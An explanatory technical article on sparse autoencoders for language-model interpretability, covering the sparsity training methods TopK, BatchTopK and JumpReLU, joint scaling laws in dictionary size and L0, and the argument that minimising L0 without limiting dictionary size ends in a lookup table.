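# Sparsity and Dictionary Size in Sparse Autoencoders: Why Minimising L0 Alone Leads to Lookup Tables

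## What a sparse autoencoder does and how it is scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to find out which concepts the larger network represents. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks through their parts. An SAE rewrites each internal state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary size D is the number of vectors available, and L0 is the average number used per input. Researchers generally want a low L0 because a sum of twenty terms is easier to interpret than a sum of five hundred. But L0 also falls as the dictionary grows, so minimising it with no limit on D produces a lookup table with one dictionary vector per input, which explains nothing about the larger network.

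### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes an activation for every token, which is a vector of d numbers. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, d is 768.

Some of those numbers, or neurons, track a single concept, but many don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit that stands for a single concept monosemantic.

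The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. On this account, a feature, meaning a concept that the network itself represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations rather than to a neuron. A d-dimensional space has only d exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d, so a network can represent far more features than it has neurons. These features interfere with each other, so when one is present, others look slightly present too. Rare features seldom occur together, so the interference causes little error. In one of the toy experiments, the network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, it represented only the two most important. When each was absent 80%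 of the time, it represented four, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Applied to a real network, the hypothesis is that every activation x is close to a sum

x ≈ z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

in which the w's are feature directions, the z's are non-negative amounts, and nearly all the z's are zero for any given token. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the intuition: a whole dataset may span very many concepts, while a single sentence or image contains few of them. The hypothesis is not the full story. Some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, as Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, point out.

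The same paper uses a small example to show why the zeros matter. It places three colours in two dimensions, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.866) and blue at (−0.5, −0.866). A dark red made of one third red lands on the point (0.33, 0), but so does a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, so the point alone doesn't identify the colour. If at most two of the three colours can be used at a time, every point has exactly one recipe, although salmon and white can no longer be represented. Without sparsity, a decomposition in higher dimensions also has many equivalent solutions. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how sparsity rules out many of these. If inputs tend to use one coordinate at a time, most rotations of the coordinates turn zeros into nonzero values, so the data determine one set of directions.

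### Encoder, decoder and loss

Nobody knows the feature directions of a real network in advance, so an SAE has to learn them. It has two halves:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + e)

x̂ = Wz + b

The encoder (top line) multiplies the activation by a matrix E with D rows, adds a bias e, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result z is the code, a list of D numbers. Each of these is a latent, and a latent is active when it is not zero. The decoder multiplies every latent by its own dictionary vector, a column of W, and adds the products up to give the reconstruction x̂. The bias b soaks up whatever all activations have in common. Training adjusts E, W, e and b by gradient descent, that is, by repeatedly nudging each number in the direction that lowers a loss. The version that Bricken and colleagues used has the loss

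‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks.

The three colour vectors can serve as a dictionary with d = 2 and D = 3. In this example, the biases are zero, each row of E is twice the matching dictionary vector, and the input is x = (0.5, 0.9).

- The encoder computes 1.00 for red, 1.06 for green and −2.06 for blue. ReLU turns the last into zero, so z = (1.00, 1.06, 0).
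- The decoder computes 1.00 × (1, 0) + 1.06 × (−0.5, 0.866), which is about (0.47, 0.92).
- The squared error is about 0.001. Two latents are active, so L0 for this input is 2. With λ = 0.01 the penalty adds about 0.021.

Real SAEs are far larger. With 131,072 latents and an L0 of 50, more than 99.9% of the latents are zero on an average token. A latent is only a candidate for a feature, because it may not match anything the network represents.

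### Controlling L0

Gradient descent can't minimise L0 directly as a term in the loss, because small changes to the latents usually leave the count unchanged. If the green latent in the example moves from 1.06 to 1.05, or blue moves from −2.06 to −2.05, the number of active latents is still 2. The count jumps by one where a latent crosses zero and is flat everywhere else, so its slope is zero wherever it is defined and gives no direction for an update. Searching directly for the best code doesn't solve the problem either. Bricken and colleagues note that finding the sparsest exact code is NP-hard even when the dictionary is given, which means no known method does it quickly in every case. An SAE's encoder computes a fast estimate instead.

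Four ways round the problem are in common use.

The **L1 penalty** replaces the count with the sum of the latents' values, which, unlike the count, has a slope. But it shrinks latents that ought to stay large. In the colour example with λ = 0.01, the coefficients that minimise total loss are 0.01 below those that reconstruct x best. Researchers also have to hold the dictionary vectors at unit length or weight the penalty by their length. Otherwise, training could halve every latent and double every vector, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

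**TopK** keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the others to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) adopted it for language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* because it needs no sparsity penalty and lets the researcher set L0 directly. Its weakness is that it uses exactly k latents for every token, even when fewer would be enough.

**BatchTopK** keeps the n × k largest latents across a batch of n inputs, so each input has k active latents only on average. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) reports a single active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so that an input's code no longer depends on the other inputs in its batch.

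**JumpReLU** gives each latent a learned threshold θ, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained such SAEs with L0 itself in the loss. L0 has no useful slope for a single input, but its average over many inputs does, because raising θ slightly switches a latent off for the few inputs where its value was just above θ. Their method estimates that average slope from the inputs where the value falls in a narrow window around θ. Reaching a particular L0 with the basic penalty still takes some trial and error with λ.

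### Reading the plot of L0 against loss

A raw squared error is hard to interpret without a scale, so researchers divide it by the squared error of a baseline that always outputs the mean activation. The result is called the normalised loss, or fraction of variance unexplained. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a reconstruction no better than the mean. Variance explained is one minus this number.

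Some papers instead put the reconstruction back into the language model and measure how much worse its predictions get. A popular version of this measure, loss recovered, compares the increase in loss with the increase caused by setting the whole activation to zero. Zeroing the activation damages the model so much that almost any SAE looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2%, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

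The dictionary size D includes dead latents, which have stopped being active, so it can overstate how many latents an SAE uses. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has been inactive for at least 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures, and 7% died in their 16-million-latent SAE when they did. They also cite an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive, so its D was almost three times the number of latents it used.

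To compare designs, a researcher trains a series of SAEs with the same dictionary size but different values of λ or k, then plots their loss against their L0. For a given design, loss falls as L0 rises, because more active latents allow a closer reconstruction. Lower values are better for both measures. An SAE with an L0 of 30 and a normalised loss of 0.2 is better than one with an L0 of 40 and the same loss, but if its loss were 0.25, neither would be better on both measures. An SAE is on the Pareto frontier if no other SAE improves on one measure without being worse on the other, and researchers who propose a new design usually argue that it improves this frontier. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs of 131,000 latents on activations of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, and found that at any given L0 JumpReLU reconstructed at least as well as TopK. In *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs,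 Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give 20 to 200 as the usual range of L0.

All such comparisons hold D fixed. Gao and colleagues made their main comparison at 32,768 latents, and Bussmann and colleagues made theirs at 12,288. The colour example shows what can happen when D changes. If we add a fourth dictionary vector, yellow, at (0.5, 0.866), halfway between red and green, the input (0.5, 0.9) needs only yellow, with a coefficient of 1.03. L0 falls from 2 to 1, the squared error drops to about 0.0003, and the loss falls too. With the original three vectors, a single latent can achieve a squared error of 0.78 at best. A point from a wider dictionary can therefore lie below and to the left of a whole curve from a narrower one without any improvement in the method. This is one reason Gao and colleagues fitted a scaling law in both D and k.

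### Why sparsity stands in for interpretability

People want an SAE's latents to be understandable to a person and to correspond to something in the network. Neither axis of the plot measures these properties. The correspondence can't be tested directly, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against.

The interpretability of latents can be measured, but at a cost. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five people judge whether latents were monosemantic, collecting 405 judgements, five for each of 81 SAEs. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated procedure. One language model reads 40 snippets of text on which a latent is active and writes a description of it. Another then uses the description to predict which further snippets activate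 the latent. The paper estimates that scoring 100,000 latents with its main methods costs between $588 and $219,100, depending on the method and the model. At the lowest rate, scoring every latent in a 16-million-latent SAE once would have cost about $94,000 at 2024 prices.

Cheaper models reduce that cost, but they don't make the score usable for training. The score is computed from a written description and another model's yes-or-no guesses about it, so it has no gradient with respect to the encoder's weights. Training would need a new score after each of many thousands of small adjustments. The score is also noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeatedly scored several SAEs during training on the standard quality tests, including automated interpretation. No test distinguished the SAEs as cleanly as squared error did, and two gave worse scores as training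 went on.

Sparsity takes little compute to measure, can be measured exactly, and can be trained for with one of the workarounds above. It might also be expected to go with interpretability, because the superposition hypothesis predicts sparse codes and a short list of active latents is less work to read. The evidence partly supports this link. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025), TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with k = 128 tended to score as less interpretable than those with k = 32. However, an SAE trained for all values of k up to 128 at once scored almost the same at both, so the number of active latents can't be the only factor. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that raising k made latents harder to explain by simple patterns of tokens. But it also made single latents better at detecting known concepts such as sentiment, and made the effect of deleting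 one more concentrated on a few output words. Both gains reversed when k came close to d. Karvonen and colleagues regard a good curve of L0 against loss as necessary but not sufficient.

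## How a wider dictionary lowers L0 at the same loss

A wider dictionary needs fewer active latents partly because it can include vectors for whole combinations of features, as yellow did for red and green in the colour example. Suppose a language model represents "French" and "legal text" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, u and v. With a third vector along u + v, a token in a French contract needs one active latent instead of two. If m features occur together on a fraction p of tokens, a vector for the combination lowers the average L0 by up to (m − 1)p. The reduction is at most 0.01 for a pair that occurs on 1% of tokens, and at most 0.04 for an equally common group of five.

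The savings shrink as the dictionary grows, because the most common combinations get their own vectors first and later vectors cover rarer ones. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, although most of these may never occur. A combined vector also fixes the proportions of its parts. If "French" is present at strength 1.2 and "legal text" at 0.8, the closest multiple of u + v is off by 0.2 in each direction, leaving a squared error of 0.08, or about 4% of the activation's squared length. Removing that error requires either a second active latent or another vector for those proportions.

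Some extra vectors also represent rare features that a narrow dictionary omits or approximates with several vectors. Others are narrower versions of vectors that the smaller dictionary already had. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, matched the latents of larger SAEs to those of smaller ones and found many that covered a sub-topic of a broader latent. All of these changes let an SAE reach the same loss with fewer active latents, so we can't tell which of them is happening from a curve of loss against width.

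Most of the extra latents are rarely active. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) ranked the latents of three SAEs by how often they were active. Over the middle of the ranking, frequency was roughly inversely proportional to rank or fell slightly faster, so the 10,000th latent was active at most about a tenth as often as the 1,000th. Frequency fell even faster in the tail.

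### The joint scaling law

Gao and colleagues measured how loss depends on D and k together. They trained TopK SAEs on activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, continuing each run until the loss had stopped improving appreciably. They then fitted the formula

L(D, k) = exp(a + b_k log k + b_D log D + g log k log D) + exp(z + h log k)

Here L is the normalised loss and the logarithms are natural. The fitted constants are a = −0.50, b_k = 0.26, b_D = −0.017, g = −0.042, z = −1.32 and h = −0.085. The formula is easier to read without the logarithms:

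L(D, k) = 0.61 × k^0.26 × D^(−w) + 0.27 × k^(−0.085), with w = 0.017 + 0.042 log k

The first term is the reducible loss, the part that a wider dictionary can remove. It falls as a power of D, and the exponent w sets how fast. Doubling the dictionary removes 12% of the reducible loss at k = 64, where w is 0.19, and 7% at k = 8, where w is 0.10. The constant g is negative, so width helps more when more latents are active. One plausible reason is that an SAE with k active latents chooses among roughly D^k combinations of vectors, so doubling D multiplies its options by 2^k.

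Although b_k is positive, more active latents lower the loss in any dictionary with more than about 490 vectors, because the g term outweighs b_k. At D = 131,072, reducible loss is proportional to k^(−0.235), so halving k raises it by 18%.

The second term doesn't contain D, so according to the formula, widening the dictionary can't reduce it. This irreducible loss falls slowly as k rises, from 0.22 at k = 8 to 0.19 at k = 64.

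The formula holds only when k is small compared with d, the dimension of the activations. As k approaches d, reconstruction becomes trivial, because d independent directions are enough to reproduce any activation. In GPT-2 small, where d is 768, Gao and colleagues found that SAEs began to approach this trivial solution at about k = 256. Some latents were active on a large share of tokens, and at k = 512 the loss depended much less on width.

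The interaction between width and sparsity has the same sign in SAEs trained on text embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text. O'Neill and colleagues trained theirs on OpenAI embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts of astronomy and computer science papers. At fixed k, loss fell as a power of width with an exponent between 0.12 and 0.18, and the exponent rose with k. They fitted no floor, so their exponents aren't directly comparable with w.

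### What it costs to halve L0

With 64 active latents and 131,072 dictionary vectors, the GPT-4 formula gives a loss of 0.374, half of which is the floor. Halving k to 32 at the same width raises the loss to 0.419. The table shows how wide the dictionary must be to bring the loss back to 0.374. Gao and colleagues did not publish these figures, which come from solving their formula for D.

| Active latents, k | Floor | Width exponent, w | Dictionary size needed, D | Increase over the row above |
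|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.188 | 0.192 | 131,072 | – |
| 32 | 0.199 | 0.163 | about 525,000 | 4 times |
| 16 | 0.211 | 0.133 | about 4.1 million | 8 times |
| 8 | 0.224 | 0.104 | about 112 million | 27 times |
| 1 | 0.267 | 0.017 | about 10^44 | about 10^36 times |

Each halving of k takes more doublings of the dictionary than the one before. The floor rises as k falls, so the reducible loss has to shrink further to keep the total at 0.374. w also falls, so each doubling lowers the loss by less.

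The lower rows are unreliable as forecasts. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE had 16 million latents, and they lacked the compute to train it to convergence, so it isn't part of the series behind the scaling law. Reaching the same loss at k = 8 would take a dictionary seven times as wide. The estimate for k = 1 is far outside anything that can be checked, and it is also extremely sensitive to one small constant. If w at k = 1 were 0.034 instead of 0.017, the width needed for the same loss would be about 10^22. The table does support the broader conclusion that the required width rises steeply as k falls.

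Even the upper rows require much more compute. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as D^0.65. If compute grows as width times tokens, going from 64 active latents to 32 takes about ten times the compute, and going from 64 to 16 takes about 300 times. Gao and colleagues point out that tokens can't keep growing more slowly than width indefinitely. An average latent is active on a fraction k/D of tokens, so at fixed k, each latent in a dictionary 100 times as wide, trained on 20 times the tokens, is active on only a fifth as many tokens.

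The table is also specific to one model. Within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed wider SAEs to reach the same loss at k = 32, and their loss fell more slowly with width.

### How firm is the floor?

Adding a floor to the loss improved the fit substantially. Gao and colleagues had not expected to need one, because an arbitrarily wide SAE could reproduce its input perfectly, whereas even a perfect language model has a loss above zero because text is inherently somewhat unpredictable.

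Their tentative explanation is that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, perhaps including some pure noise. To test how SAEs perform on noise, they trained them on random Gaussian vectors of 768 dimensions with k = 32. Loss fell with width, but with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of the same dimension. At 0.04, making the dictionary eight times as wide removes about 8% of the error. Over the range of widths that is practical to train, a loss that falls this slowly is hard to distinguish from a constant, so the floor in the formula may in fact be falling slowly with width.

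Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *The Geometric Wall*, based on the shape of the activations. They treat a layer's activations as points near a surface in the d-dimensional space. The surface's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions one can move along it, and its curvature is how quickly it bends away from a flat approximation. An SAE adds up straight vectors, so a curved surface should be harder to reproduce than a flat one.

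To separate the effects of intrinsic dimension and curvature, they built 150 artificial surfaces in 128 dimensions, with intrinsic dimensions from 4 to 16 and varying curvature. They trained TopK SAEs on each surface with k = 32 and dictionaries of 256 to 4,096 vectors. Among the curved surfaces of dimension 7 or more, intrinsic dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast loss fell as the dictionary widened, and curvature alone for 9%. Curvature alone accounted for 51% of the variation in the error left at the largest width, and intrinsic dimension alone for 23%. The SAEs reconstructed 13 exactly flat surfaces almost perfectly.

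The result for dimension matches a simple covering argument. Halving the distance between points spread over a line takes twice as many points, but over an eight-dimensional surface it takes about 2^8, or 256, times as many. The higher the dimension, the less each extra dictionary vector improves the fit.

The strongest form of the claim about curvature is harder to accept. Zaher and colleagues argue that, when k is small, some error survives even with infinitely many dictionary vectors, because any k of them span only a flat space. But the SAE can choose a different set of vectors for every activation. With enough vectors, one of them points almost exactly at any given activation and a single latent is enough, as Gao and colleagues also recognised. The residual error that Zaher and colleagues describe is proportional to curvature times the square of the distance to the point of approximation,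 and that distance shrinks as the dictionary grows. The experiments support the more cautious claim in their conclusion, where they describe an error that width reduces only slowly over the sizes people can train and leave the infinite limit open.

### The law differs between layers

GPT-4's constants come from a single layer. Zaher and colleagues measured how much the trade-off between width and L0 changes in other layers and models, using 844 JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that covers every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Most layers had SAEs of only two widths, too few to estimate a floor, so the team fitted a formula without a floor at all 68 layers and the full formula at six layers with more widths.

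At k = 50, the width exponent was high in the earliest layers, dropped in the middle ones, and rose again to a peak about five-sixths of the way through the model. The peak was within about 0.03 of 0.181, the value the GPT-4 formula gives for the same relative depth.

That agreement is weaker than it looks, since the GPT-4 exponent describes only the reducible loss, while the exponents for all 68 Gemma layers describe the total loss, which falls more slowly because it includes the floor. At the three layers of the smaller Gemma model where Zaher and colleagues could separate the floor, the exponent for reducible loss was 0.38 to 0.40, about twice GPT-4's. None of those layers is exactly five-sixths of the way through the model, so this comparison is also inexact. But it suggests that the constants used for the table would be quite different for another model.

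The intrinsic dimension and curvature of the activations predicted the exponents well. Zaher and colleagues fitted a model with these two properties to some layers and tested it on held-out blocks of neighbouring layers, leaving a gap between the two sets. It explained 83% of the variance in the smaller Gemma model and 96% in the larger one. No formula based on depth alone explained more than 18%. At the six layers with an estimated floor, the floor was higher where dimension and curvature were higher. Six layers is a small sample, and the two properties rise together in real models, so the artificial surfaces are better evidence of the separate effect of each.

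The Gemma results also don't show the best loss possible at each width. The SAEs with a million latents were trained on 16 billion tokens, about a quarter of what convergence would require if Gao and colleagues' relationship held for them. A wider dictionary makes a lower loss possible but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. In the first two layers of the larger model, the wider of the two common SAEs had the higher loss at k = 50.

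### Width needs data

An SAE can learn a useful vector for a rare feature or combination only if it trains on enough examples of it. If a feature occurs on a fraction p of tokens and the training set holds U independent activations, the chance that the feature never appears in the set is (1 − p)^U. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens has a 37% chance of being absent from a training set of a million activations, and repeating the same activations doesn't reduce that chance.

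To test how much this matters, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, 2026) trained 96 BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, all with k = 32. They varied the dictionary size, the total amount of training, and the number of distinct activations in the training set, which they repeated as needed to reach that total. They then measured reconstruction on unseen text. The table gives the lowest normalised loss at each width for the shortest and longest runs.

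| Dictionary size, D | Loss after 128 million tokens | Loss after 1.28 billion tokens | Different activations needed in the longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.361 | 0.347 | 20 million |
| 32,000 | 0.339 | 0.319 | 40 million |
| 64,000 | 0.335 | 0.297 | 80 million |
| 128,000 | 0.327 | 0.280 | 160 million |

The last column gives the size of the smallest training set that came within 0.005 of the best result. This size doubles each time the dictionary does. The benefit of width shrinks with less training. Going from 32,000 to 64,000 latents lowered the loss by 0.022 in the long runs but by only 0.004 in the short ones. When the short runs used just one million different activations, the 64,000-latent SAE did barely better than the 16,000-latent one, at 0.414 against 0.420.

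This puts a practical limit on lowering L0 by widening the dictionary. If the doubling continued, the dictionary of 4.1 million vectors in the GPT-4 table would need about 5 billion different activations, and the one of 112 million about 140 billion. These figures only give a sense of scale, because they apply a result from one model to another.

Koriagin and colleagues also fitted a scaling law, with a ceiling of 0.760 on variance explained, or a floor of 0.24 on unexplained variance. The GPT-4 formula has a floor of 0.20 at k = 32. The width exponents differ much more, at 0.49 for Llama and 0.16 for GPT-4. Yet over the widths in the table, each doubling lowered the loss by 6% to 8% in the Llama runs, close to the 6% or so that the GPT-4 formula gives. Over a short range, a law with a higher floor and a larger exponent can look similar to one with a lower floor and a smaller exponent, but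 the two can diverge when extrapolated. Koriagin and colleagues trained each SAE only once, so they have no estimate of how much their results vary between runs.

### When extra latents tile a single feature

A wider dictionary is not necessarily a better inventory of the network's concepts. Some features are curved surfaces, or manifolds, rather than single directions, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering one manifold with more and more latents.

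Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, illustrate this with a circle. Four vectors, pointing up, down, left and right, can reproduce every point on it exactly, but most points need two of them. If the vectors are spaced evenly around the circle, a single active latent can approximate each point. The average error is 18% of the variance with four vectors, 5% with eight and 0.6% with 24. So 24 latents with an L0 of 1 can reconstruct the circle almost as well as four latents with an L0 of 2. The SAEs that Michaud and colleagues trained on the circle with an L1 penalty spread their latents around it in this way, and the loss kept falling until they had dozens of latents.

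The wider SAE has cut one circle into 24 arcs, which are not 24 separate concepts. The worry is that an SAE might split common features in the same way, using latents that could have represented rarer ones.

Michaud and colleagues worked out when that would happen. In their model, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature represented by n latents falls as n^−β. The SAE distributes its D latents to minimise the total loss. At the minimum, moving a latent from one feature to another cannot lower the loss, so each feature gets latents in proportion to its frequency raised to the power 1/(1 + β).

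If β is larger than α, tiling soon stops being worthwhile and the number of features found grows in proportion to D. If β is smaller than α, the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary becomes, so the number of features found grows only as D^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, increasing the number of latents tenfold increases the number of features found only fivefold.

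A single manifold can be enough to cause the problem. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, and every other feature needed just one latent. When β was much smaller than α, a simulated SAE with 100 million latents learned 3 million features and used nearly all its remaining latents on the manifold. Its loss still fell smoothly with width, so a researcher looking only at the scaling curve would not notice the problem.

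Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this, but their evidence suggests they probably don't. The circle is a special case because all its points are the same distance from the centre. On higher-dimensional hollow spheres, some SAEs used more than 10,000 latents without the loss levelling off. But real features also vary in strength, and when the team let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis.

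They also looked for signs of tiling in trained SAEs. Latents that tile one small surface should have dictionary vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. In SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had such a close neighbour. In one SAE they examined more closely, the latents with the closest neighbours were all paired with dead latents. SAEs trained on an older image model, Inception-v1, had many more near-identical vectors, though these may be plain duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage.

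The estimates of α are too rough to show whether runaway tiling occurs. Michaud and colleagues plotted latent frequency against rank for two Gemma SAEs, found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and took these to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the slope is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative and rule out runaway tiling. Peter and Søgaard measured steeper slopes, between −1.00 and −1.20, which give an α between 0 and 0.2. That would allow tiling only on manifolds with a very small β, such as the hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, where β was about 0.05. All of these estimates assume that latents match features one to one, which would be false if tiling occurred.

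### Why loss is an unfair comparison across widths

Gao and colleagues wrote that comparing loss across dictionary sizes is "not a fair comparison". A lower loss is directly useful in a language model, however the model achieves it, because people train the model for its predictions, whereas they train an SAE for its latents and use the reconstruction only to check them. A wider SAE gets a lower loss more easily because its code can carry more information. Identifying an active latent takes more bits in a dictionary of 4.1 million latents than in one of 131,072, because there are more to choose from, but L0 counts it as one in both.

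The same objection applies to comparing L0 at equal loss. In the table for GPT-4, the SAE with 16 active latents looks four times as simple as the one with 64, but its dictionary is 31 times as large. Its explanation for a single token has fewer terms, while anyone trying to understand the whole dictionary has about 4 million more vectors to learn.

None of this makes wider dictionaries worse. Gao and colleagues found that their other measures of quality, including how well single latents detect known concepts, generally improved with width. Latents in wider SAEs were also easier to describe with simple patterns of tokens. O'Neill and colleagues saw the opposite in automated interpretability, where scores tended to be higher for smaller D and k, probably because broader latents are easier to describe. They changed D and k together in their main comparison, so it is unclear how much of the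 difference comes from width. The plot of L0 against loss doesn't show either effect. Gao and colleagues say its frontier "degenerates in the limit", where the dictionary is infinitely wide and k is 1.

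## One active latent per input: the SAE as a lookup table

The argument that minimising L0 with no limit on D ends in a lookup table has four steps:

1. Fix an acceptable loss, say 7% of the variance.
2. Among all the SAEs that reach it, prefer the one with the lowest L0.
3. Neither the loss nor L0 includes a charge for D, so extra dictionary vectors cost nothing.
4. An SAE with one vector per activation has a loss of zero and an L0 of 1. With no active latents, an SAE can only output its bias b, so almost every input needs at least one.

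The true minimum L0 is slightly below 1, because the loss is an average over tokens. An SAE could reproduce 93% of tokens exactly and leave the other 7% with no active latents. This would give an L0 of 0.93 and a loss of about 0.07.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that minimising L0 increases the dictionary size D until L0 reaches 1. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 can reconstruct everything perfectly "while being completely structure-less and uninteresting".

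Replacing L0 with the L1 penalty doesn't help. If the dictionary vectors have length 1, the latents' values add up to at least the length of the reconstruction, because a path made of several steps is never shorter than the straight line between its ends. A single latent pointing straight at the activation reaches that minimum, while several latents pointing in different directions exceed it.

### Three ways to fill the dictionary

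Three different dictionaries lead to one active latent per input, and they contain different amounts of information about the network.

The first is a table of the training activations, with D equal to the number of distinct activations. The SAE reproduces each of these exactly, and for a new activation it returns the most similar one in the table, which is nearest-neighbour search. Ayonrinde and colleagues make the same comparison for extremely sparse SAEs. They also consider a table with a row for every 128-token text that GPT-2 could read, which is about 10^602 rows with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In either table, the dictionary only relabels the data, so it doesn't make the network any easier to understand.

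The second is a grid of vectors so fine that every activation points in nearly the same direction as one of them. The coefficient supplies the length. Building this grid requires no data. Gao and colleagues start training with random dictionary vectors and encoder rows parallel to them, and note that this starting point is optimal in the limit of infinite width. The same grid would work equally well for GPT-4, GPT-2 or random noise, so it contains no information about any of them.

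The third dictionary uses far fewer vectors and places them where activations are common, so that each cluster of similar activations shares one. We can learn something about the network from these clusters, since one might collect tokens from French contracts. The clusters would be the features if every activation contained only one feature, but if activations contain several at once, as the superposition hypothesis holds, most clusters will correspond to combinations of features.

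### Vector quantisation and k-means

Compression engineers call the k = 1 case vector quantisation. They replace each signal with the closest vector in a fixed codebook and store only that vector's index. They usually train the codebook with the k-means algorithm, which alternates between assigning each signal to its nearest codebook vector and moving each vector to the mean of the signals assigned to it. The k in k-means is the number of clusters, which corresponds to D here, not L0.

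Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, treat representing each signal by one vector, with a coefficient of 1, as the extreme case of sparse coding. If the coefficient can vary, this becomes gain-shape vector quantisation, where the gain is the strength and the shape is the direction. *Dictionary learning of sound speed profiles* (2016) describes this as quantising only the shapes. An SAE with k = 1 is very close to gain-shape vector quantisation. The main difference is that an SAE's latents can't be negative, so opposite directions need two vectors.

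K-SVD, which Aharon and colleagues introduced, extends k-means by letting each signal use up to k dictionary vectors instead of one. It first finds the coefficients for each signal. It then updates the dictionary vectors one at a time, fitting each vector and its coefficients to the residual left by the other vectors. When k is 1, each signal uses only one vector, so each vector is fitted directly to the signals that use it. If the coefficients must also equal 1, the best fit is the mean of those signals, and the algorithm becomes k-means.

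Schnass (2014), in *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries*, works out what a one-vector code optimises. For an activation x and a dictionary vector w of length 1, the best coefficient is w · x, and the squared error that remains is

‖x‖² − (w · x)²

The best latent is therefore the one with the largest projection, and training amounts to maximising the largest squared projection, averaged over inputs.

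When each input is the sum of two parts, allowing only one active latent can pull the dictionary away from those parts. Schnass gives an example with a closely related criterion that uses absolute projections instead of squared ones. Every signal in the example is the sum of two perpendicular vectors at equal strength, with random signs. Tilting one of the true vectors slightly towards another improves the criterion, because the tilted vector fits some of the signals containing both better than either original vector does. Signals that contain the first vector but not the second are fit as well as before, because their other part still has an exact match in the dictionary. The true vectors are therefore not a local optimum when the code may use only one vector per signal.

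Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, describe SAEs geometrically as a generalisation of k-means. A TopK SAE divides activation space into regions, each with its own set of k active latents. There are as many possible regions as there are ways to choose k latents from a dictionary of D. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite an SAE for GPT-2 that has 25,000 latents, with an average of 65 active per token. If exactly 65 were active every time, there would be about 10^195 possible sets, all drawn from the same 25,000 vectors. With k = 1, there are at most 25,000 regions, each with its own vector.

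Budd and colleagues also show that this sharing reduces accuracy. They placed 100 points in a plane in three clusters and compared three methods. K-means, which replaces each point with the centre of its cluster, had the highest error, and a TopK SAE had a lower error. K-means plus a separate best-fitting line through each cluster had the lowest, but the position along one cluster's line is unrelated to the position along another's. The SAE is less accurate than this last method, but its latents can keep the same meaning across regions. An SAE with one active latent loses this benefit because no vector is shared between regions.

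### How large a grid would have to be

The GPT-2 SAE with 65 active latents explains 93% of the variance. To match that with a single active latent, a grid needs a vector within about 15.3 degrees of every activation, because the unexplained share is the squared sine of the angle between the vector and the activation.

On a circle, each vector covers an arc of 30.7 degrees, so 12 vectors are enough. In three dimensions, each vector covers a cap that takes up 1.8% of the sphere's surface, so covering the sphere takes at least 57. In d dimensions, the cap's share of the surface shrinks roughly as the sine of half that arc, about 0.265, to the power d − 1. For GPT-2 small, with d = 768, that is about 0.265^767. If the activations were evenly spread over all directions, covering them would take about 2^1470 vectors.

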